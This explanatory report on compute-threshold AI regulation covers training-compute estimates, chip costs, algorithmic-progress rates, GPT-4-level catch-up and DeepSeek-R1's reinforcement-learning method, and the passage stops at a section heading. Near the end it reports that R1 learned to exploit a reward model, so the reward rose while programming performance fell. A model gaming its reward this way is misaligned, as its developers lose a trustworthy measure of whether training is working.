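# Compute-based AI governance when capable systems need smaller training runs

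## Why regulators measure training compute

Compute-based AI governance regulates artificial intelligence through the computing power that goes into it. Its best-known tool is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer takes on extra legal duties, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI developers sets one at 10^26. Lawmakers chose computation because the most capable models had also taken the most computation to train. Developers have since found ways to reach a given level of ability with much smaller training runs.

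### Operations, chips and money

An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic spent on producing a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, chip speed corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

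Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and usually by far the largest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training is all the training after that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, reports that post-training taught the models to follow instructions and use tools, and improved their coding and reasoning. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. One answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use far more compute for inference than its developer used for training.

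For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process a token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so

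C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure Meta reported. The formula also fits older models. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23, against the 3.14 × 10^23 that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists.

A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only some of its parameters, and the convention is to count only those when estimating training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and estimates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's legal threshold instead of below it, but most of those operations never take place.

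Meta's engineers also reported that, with 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips working together, each chip performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 41 percent of its theoretical maximum. That is 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and one of 10^25 takes about 7 million. In the table, each chip-hour costs $2.80.

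| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Rental cost at $2.80 an hour | Time on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $19 million | 18 days |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 26 million | $74 million | 67 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $194 million | 177 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 694 million | $1.9 billion | almost 5 years |

The hourly chip price is an assumption, chosen to be close to two market measures. The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts an H100 at $2.82 an hour, while EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Heim and Koessler's estimate was much lower, at $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. They assumed $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic, and their total implies that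 each chip delivers around 7 × 10^14 FLOP per second, well above what Meta achieved. At Meta's speed, the same run would cost $125 million at $1.80 an hour. Rental prices can also rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), one-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March. All of these cost estimates cover only the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments.

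### What scaling laws predict

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is useful to a regulator only if it tracks what the model can do. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error (its "loss") falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. Meta used scaling laws to plan Llama 3. It trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best balance of size and data at each budget, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This predicted an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is very close to what Meta built. Meta also extrapolated from loss to the share of correct answers on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, and only slightly underestimated the finished model's score.

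That is an impressive forecast over more than three orders of magnitude, but it applies to one developer's recipe, since the small models shared the large model's design and data. Another developer with better data or a better method might need less compute to reach the same score.

Abilities also change less regularly than loss as training compute increases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because answers are marked all-or-nothing, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. The article responds that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Whichever view is right, regulators cannot use the smooth curve in loss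 to predict how many FLOP it will take for a particular dangerous ability to appear.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They still favoured using it, for practical reasons.

Training compute is easy to measure, because a developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of chip use. A company also estimates how much it will need before committing tens of thousands of chips, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, before training starts. The model's abilities can't be tested that early. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without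 seeing the training data or the model's design. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler added that compute is hard to game, since a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods ends up with a worse model. They acknowledged, however, that better algorithms would lower the compute needed for any given ability.

Some proponents of compute thresholds argue that because training compute is a crude measure, it should trigger only low-cost duties that a regulator can lift again, chiefly notification and testing. The test results should then decide whether the developer must do anything costly. They point to similar arrangements elsewhere, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article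 in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends the same design by arguing that the alternative, testing every new model for dangerous abilities, would be expensive, that most of the tests would find nothing, and that the largest companies could most easily afford them.

The United States became the first country to adopt a compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the federal government, report how they protected the models against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. No model known at the time exceeded the threshold, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported one that did. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

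Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data) usually adds around 1 percent to the total. Other firms may also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting compute for each version would be a heavy burden. Heim and Koessler knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. But they expected it to improve all models more or less together, and thought a well-tuned small model was unlikely to outperform one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. A good part of their case depends on this forecast, which they made in 2024.

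### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so a fixed number in law is a poor way to track it. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The known harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already appear in models far below either threshold.

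Her main evidence is that small models repeatedly outperformed larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average of the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. She credits cleaner data, better fine-tuning, training on the outputs of stronger models, and techniques that use extra computation when the model answers, which a count of training FLOP doesn't include.

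This evidence is weaker against compute thresholds than it first appears, because Hooker mostly compares parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. Training a small model can take a lot of compute if its developer uses enough text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. That took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the figure for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Part of the progress of small models therefore comes from using compute on more data instead of more parameters. The rest is a real gain in capability for a given amount of compute, which a fixed threshold cannot account for.

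Hooker also complained that the policies of the time did not state whether to count every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, or how to treat a product built from several models that are each below the threshold. She observed that two models with the same FLOP count receive the same treatment even if only one of them had safety training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, warned that developers might work on staying under the threshold instead of reducing risk.

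In a later version of their paper, Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds. They see a threshold as a filter, which only has to be good enough to decide who gets a closer look. They also expected the relation between compute and risk to shift gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Hooker wanted thresholds that move automatically with each year's models and an index that combines compute with other measures, while Heim and Koessler wanted regular updates and capability tests. They disagree about how fast the relation between compute and risk changes, which is an empirical question.

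### Filters, caps and control over chips

Much of the debate about compute conflates three policies that have different requirements for the measurement. The threshold in the 2023 order was a filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes it as preselecting models that might be dangerous for more scrutiny. Errors in a filter are fairly tolerable. The developer of a harmless model that gets flagged loses some time on paperwork and tests. If the filter misses a dangerous model, that model escapes scrutiny, but the regulator still learns something from the models it flags.

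A cap forbids training runs above a certain size. Because no later test can show that a particular run is safe, the cap alone has to do what Heim and Koessler wanted capability tests to do. Mistakes also do more harm, since a cap set too low prohibits useful work and one set too high permits the dangerous runs it is meant to prevent. Developers also have far more reason to evade a prohibition than a requirement to file a form.

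*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that large clusters of chips can be detected, that suppliers can withhold chips, that chips can be counted, and that very few companies can make them. A government can use these facts to see who is building what, to direct computing power towards some users and away from others, and to enforce rules it has made for other reasons. None of this depends on the size of any single training run. A company short of chips has less computing power for experiments, post-training and serving users, as well as for pretraining. The 2023 order included a small hardware measure of this kind, which required owners to report computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever they used them for.

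Some controls on hardware also depend on a training-compute threshold. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required data centres to check the identity of some customers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that this duty would have applied only to customers renting enough computing power to train a model above the bill's own threshold. Any flaw in the threshold is therefore also a flaw in a hardware control designed this way.

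### The argument and where it can fail

Behind a compute threshold lies an argument with three premises, where C stands for the number in the law:

1. A dangerous capability needs at least C FLOP of training.
2. Training runs of that size are few, and an authority can see them.
3. The law counts the compute that produces the capability.

If all three are true, a rule for training runs above C covers every model with the dangerous capability and imposes a tolerable burden. Any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

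Better training methods undermine the claim that danger starts at a fixed amount of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimated that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute would. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 about two and a half years later. A threshold of 10^26 would then miss models with that ability, even if runs of that size remained rare, conspicuous and correctly counted. Specialised systems may never have needed that much compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that AI tools for particular biological tasks use roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models.

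The premise about numbers and visibility can fail even if C is exactly right. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. An office that can examine a handful of models closely may not be able to do the same for dozens. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed US threshold of 10^25, saying it would burden smaller developers. He put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

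Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many data centres, making it harder to detect at any one site. The article in Transformer argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. This is persuasive at 10^26 FLOP, where chip rental alone costs nearly $200 million. It is less persuasive at 10^25 FLOP, where rental costs about $19 million, which many more organisations could afford.

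Training compute understates a model's capability when some of that capability comes from compute that the law doesn't count. One such source is inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could train a model below the threshold and then make it as powerful as models above it by letting it compute for longer on each problem. This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. But a threshold that included inference would be much harder for a regulator to apply, because it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Another source is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's own training run may be small because it builds on the teacher's, which somebody else has already paid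 for.

These failures call for different fixes, which conflict with one another. If methods have improved, the obvious response is to lower C, but on the 2028 forecast a move from 10^26 to 10^25 would double the number of models a regulator has to deal with and bring in developers with much less money. Raising C to keep the number manageable lets more capable models through. A wider definition of training compute covers more of what produces a capability, but regulators would lose the simple, early measurement that was the reason for using compute.

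A threshold can be set at the wrong level even though compute still matters. If a new method lets a developer reach last year's best performance with a tenth of the FLOP, the old threshold is too high for that level of ability. But if the method keeps improving with scale, a company that applies it to ten times as much compute will still build the stronger model, and whoever controls the chips can still influence who is able to do so. Evidence that a small run has matched an older, larger one therefore supports moving the threshold, but showing that compute no longer matters would require evidence that adding compute no longer improves capability.

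## GPT-4's level of capability, reached with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has never published its training compute. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. Other developers have since built models that score as well or better with much smaller training runs. The faster the compute needed for a given level of capability falls, the sooner a fixed threshold will stop covering the abilities lawmakers meant it to cover.

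### The models that caught up

In autumn 2024, Hyperdimensional reported that models with 8 billion parameters already matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks, but it did not name the models or the benchmarks. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 4 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives firmer figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which combines estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 21.5. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scores 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scores at least 25. Even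 if LG trained its 1.2 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B, the training would have taken only 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of GPT-4's compute. One reader who debated the results with Scher could not explain that model's performance.

Scher also fitted a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to score 20 or more. Between March 2023 and July 2025, the requirement fell by a factor of about 8.6 a year, or 150 over the 28 months, from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.3 × 10^23. At $2.80 per chip-hour, the cost of renting chips for the final run drops from $39 million to about $260,000.

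However, matching GPT-4's score doesn't prove that a later model matches its ability. Developers of later models know the popular benchmarks and can train for them, and test questions leak into training data over time. The index also favours recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, which almost nobody trained models to do in 2023, so GPT-4's score may understate how well it did the work people gave it at the time. The index's scores for some older models are only estimates, and Scher could not establish how the publisher arrived at them.

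Running the model also uses up some of the compute saved in training. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with a tenth of the training compute. But it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and the extra tokens make it more expensive to use.

These problems probably inflate the factor of 150, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, because DeepSeek's model scores three times as high as GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute. The problems matter more for very small models. A regulator worried about help with cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens can't infer from ten general benchmarks that EXAONE 4.0 1.2B gives as much help as GPT-4 did. The regulator would have to test the model directly for those abilities.

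### How researchers measure the decline

Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, although the term usually includes better data as well as better algorithms. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f. A developer's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by f, the amount it would have needed to reach the same performance with the old method.

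The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's error on standard collections of text, and started from a common form of scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. To bring in progress over time, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

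N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of release and Y₀ a reference year. A later model thus behaves as if it were larger and had seen more data than it really had. Fitting the equation to the 231 models gives n and d, and because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. Their central result was 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 14 months.

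Prices give a similar figure. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the cost of reaching a fixed score with models that anyone can download has fallen about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

Later estimates of the fall in training compute are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from another team led by Anson Ho, put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models from different years. As a check, the team also looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho surveyed all these results and gave his own best guess, which he said could easily change.

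| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed level |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6× (main method); about 10× (direct comparison, ranging from 2× to 400×) |
| Scher | Benchmark scores including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted average) |
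| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, while Scher's benchmark scores reflect it. Training models to reason at length may by itself have produced a tenfold gain on some tests. Scher also included distilled models, which other researchers try to exclude, because later developers will have existing models to learn from.

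He calls his measure "catch-up" progress, to distinguish it from the rate at which improved methods advance the most capable models. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a regulator who wants to know when developers will be able to reproduce an existing ability with less training compute than a threshold. It gives little information about when a new ability will appear.

Noise also accounts for some of the difference. Scher's method uses the lowest compute at each capability level, so a single underestimate can set the trend. For scores of 45 and above, it gives an implausible fall of 30,000 times a year. The first model at that level, Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used far less about a week later, though training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which a critic had suspected of driving the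 result, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The statistical method assumes that every developer is equally efficient at any given date. Epoch AI reports an argument that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

For recent years, a factor of about 10 a year seems the most reasonable working estimate. It is close to the 8.6 that Scher found at GPT-4's level, and it is Ho's best guess. The estimate of 60 depends too heavily on a few steep trend lines, and the estimate of 3 covers an earlier period and leaves out post-training.

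If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes 1/log₁₀(r) years. For an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, this gives:

| Yearly fall | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60× | about 7 months | just over 13 months |

Suppose a legislature sets its compute threshold at the right level but needs two years to amend it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the threshold will be 9 times too high by the time it is amended, or 100 times too high if the yearly factor is 10.

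### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates treat a better method as equally useful to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small models with older and newer components and measuring how much compute each change saved. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Even after they added generous estimates for changes they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold, whereas the trend found by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

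Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. Before 2017, the usual design for a language model was the LSTM, which reads text one token after another. The transformer, which nearly all language models now use, processes many tokens at once. Its advantage grows with compute. According to Epoch AI, the experiments showed that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for 2023, the advantage is 352 times. A better way of dividing compute between parameters and data adds a factor of 3.7 at that size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only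 20-fold, less than hardware improved over the same time.

This makes it risky to extend the yearly rates down to very small training runs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If most gains depend on scale, that point is further away than a simple extrapolation suggests. A limit on compute might also slow the discovery of better methods, because some look unremarkable until somebody tries them on a large model.

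The finding is a much weaker reason to discount the GPT-4 case. GPT-4 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain why later models matched it with less compute. Those later models also took between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP to train, far more than the models in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. They ran no experiments on data and considered no methods from after 2023.

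Better training data is a more likely cause of the recent decline. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with improvements in public training data since 2019. The data contributed more in their small-scale experiment, although they call it naive to conclude that most progress in those years was simply better data engineering. Any developer can download the datasets they tested, so if most of the gain comes from such data, small developers can benefit much more easily than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

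### Do new dangers still appear first in large runs?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave the best-known reply to the claim that efficiency gains make compute thresholds ineffective, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2024). They accept that better methods let more people build a model of a given ability, but point out that the same methods also let the developers with the most compute build more capable models. If a new technique makes training ten times as efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can build what used to take 10^25, and a developer with 10^26 can build what would have taken 10^27. The second developer is still ahead by a factor of 100. New dangerous abilities should therefore still appear first in the largest training runs, which a threshold can cover.

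Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how far compute, release date and developer each explained the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance among the top models. The compute behind the top score rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while the methods that all developers shared improved by a factor of only 7.5. Yet the smallest training run that a major developer needed to reach a modest score, one first reached by January 2023, shrank by a factor of 50. This closely fits what Pilz, Heim and Brown would expect, with small runs catching up with old abilities while large ones produce the new ones.

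In the same data, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom, even after adjusting for developer and release period. A well-made model trained with 10^25 FLOP can therefore outperform a poorly made one trained with 10^26, and a regulator who set a threshold between them would flag only the less capable model.

The study also ends just as developers were changing how they spend compute. A September 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it took a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. Ho noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most capable model always comes from the largest training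 run.

GPT-5 still came from a company with a great deal of compute, so a weaker form of Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument holds. The developers with the most compute will probably reach new abilities first, though perhaps not in their largest training runs. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, also expected frontier capabilities to keep arising at the highest levels of compute spending, but warned that the compute that regulators count may be a shrinking part of what produces those capabilities.

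### The time left to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has proposed using the delay between an ability's first appearance and its spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". When a leading model is good at finding security flaws, for example, software companies can use it to find and repair their own flaws before cheaper models give that ability to everyone. On this view, a compute threshold is still useful after small models have caught up, because it only has to cover the first few dangerous models, which warn people that they need defences against the later ones.

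Whether this works depends on how long the delay lasts. At the rates in the table above, an ability takes between one and four years to spread from runs of 10^26 FLOP to runs of 10^24, which cost only about $2 million in chip rental. A year may be enough to repair widely used software, but it is a short time to stockpile medical supplies or pass a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

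The calculation also assumes that newcomers have to train their own model. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but then run on a cluster of only a few. If its developer publishes the trained parameters, or someone steals them, the delay ends at once, whatever the rate of algorithmic progress.

The delay begins when a developer first has the ability, which may be months before anyone outside the company knows. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after studying the company from the inside for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October and had not yet released them.

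Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that on tasks with a clear definition of success, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this share was uncertain.

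METR measured how fast the best models improve, not how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls. A rough calculation connects the two. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The calculation assumes that this holds for Anthropic, that its methods used to become three times as efficient each year, and that capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute then used to grow by 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. Doubling the pace of capability improvement would require growth of 15 × 15 = 225 times a year. If compute still supplies a factor of 5, better methods must supply a factor of 45. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about seven months instead of 2.1 years.

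The assumptions are crude, and METR's doubts also apply to the result. Its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

Faster progress at Anthropic does not necessarily shorten the time other developers need to match its latest model. If Anthropic keeps its new methods secret, it pulls further ahead, and that time might even grow. The time shrinks if rivals learn the methods or get a similar boost from using AI in their own research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions partly on these grounds. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could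 give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, which leaves governments with less evidence about how much time they have.

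## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. R1 matched o1, then OpenAI's best-known reasoning model, on mathematics tests. Training R1 took about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. Much of its strength came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and from the long reasoning it writes out each time somebody uses it. Early compute rules barely addressed either use of compute.

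### The compute behind V3 and R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model from December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open models. The chip-hours support the estimate. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours, running 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for a little under two months. Each chip therefore had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, which is plausible because Meta achieved somewhat more. The low total comes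 mainly from V3's mixture-of-experts design.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the additional cost of the reasoning training. Both papers assume that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
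| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. Its reinforcement learning took about 4 percent as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. Epoch AI had estimated that it used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's figures.

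These sums cover only the final runs, not DeepSeek's earlier research or its experiments with designs, methods and data. The R1 figures also omit trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. The 5,000 hours for V3's post-training don't include training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. The $294,000 for R1 is the easiest figure to misread, because it excludes V3's pretraining, which R1 also needed and which cost 18 times as much.

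### How the model learns from its own answers

DeepSeek's method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied it to the pretrained V3 without first showing the model any examples of good reasoning. The training repeats four steps.

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task, and writes 16 separate answers.
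2. A program scores them. In mathematics it compares the final result with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format.
3. The program compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The computer adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. It limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

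Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. The update favours a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

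DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, during which the model produced about 5.3 million answers to some 208,000 different questions. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The score reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The model also began to write much longer solutions and to go back over its own steps, though no one had told it to check its work. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

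R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 more examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

The method works best where a program can check whether an answer is right. To reward helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use scores from another model, and R1 learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. In one experiment the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 updates.

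### What reinforcement learning owes to pretraining

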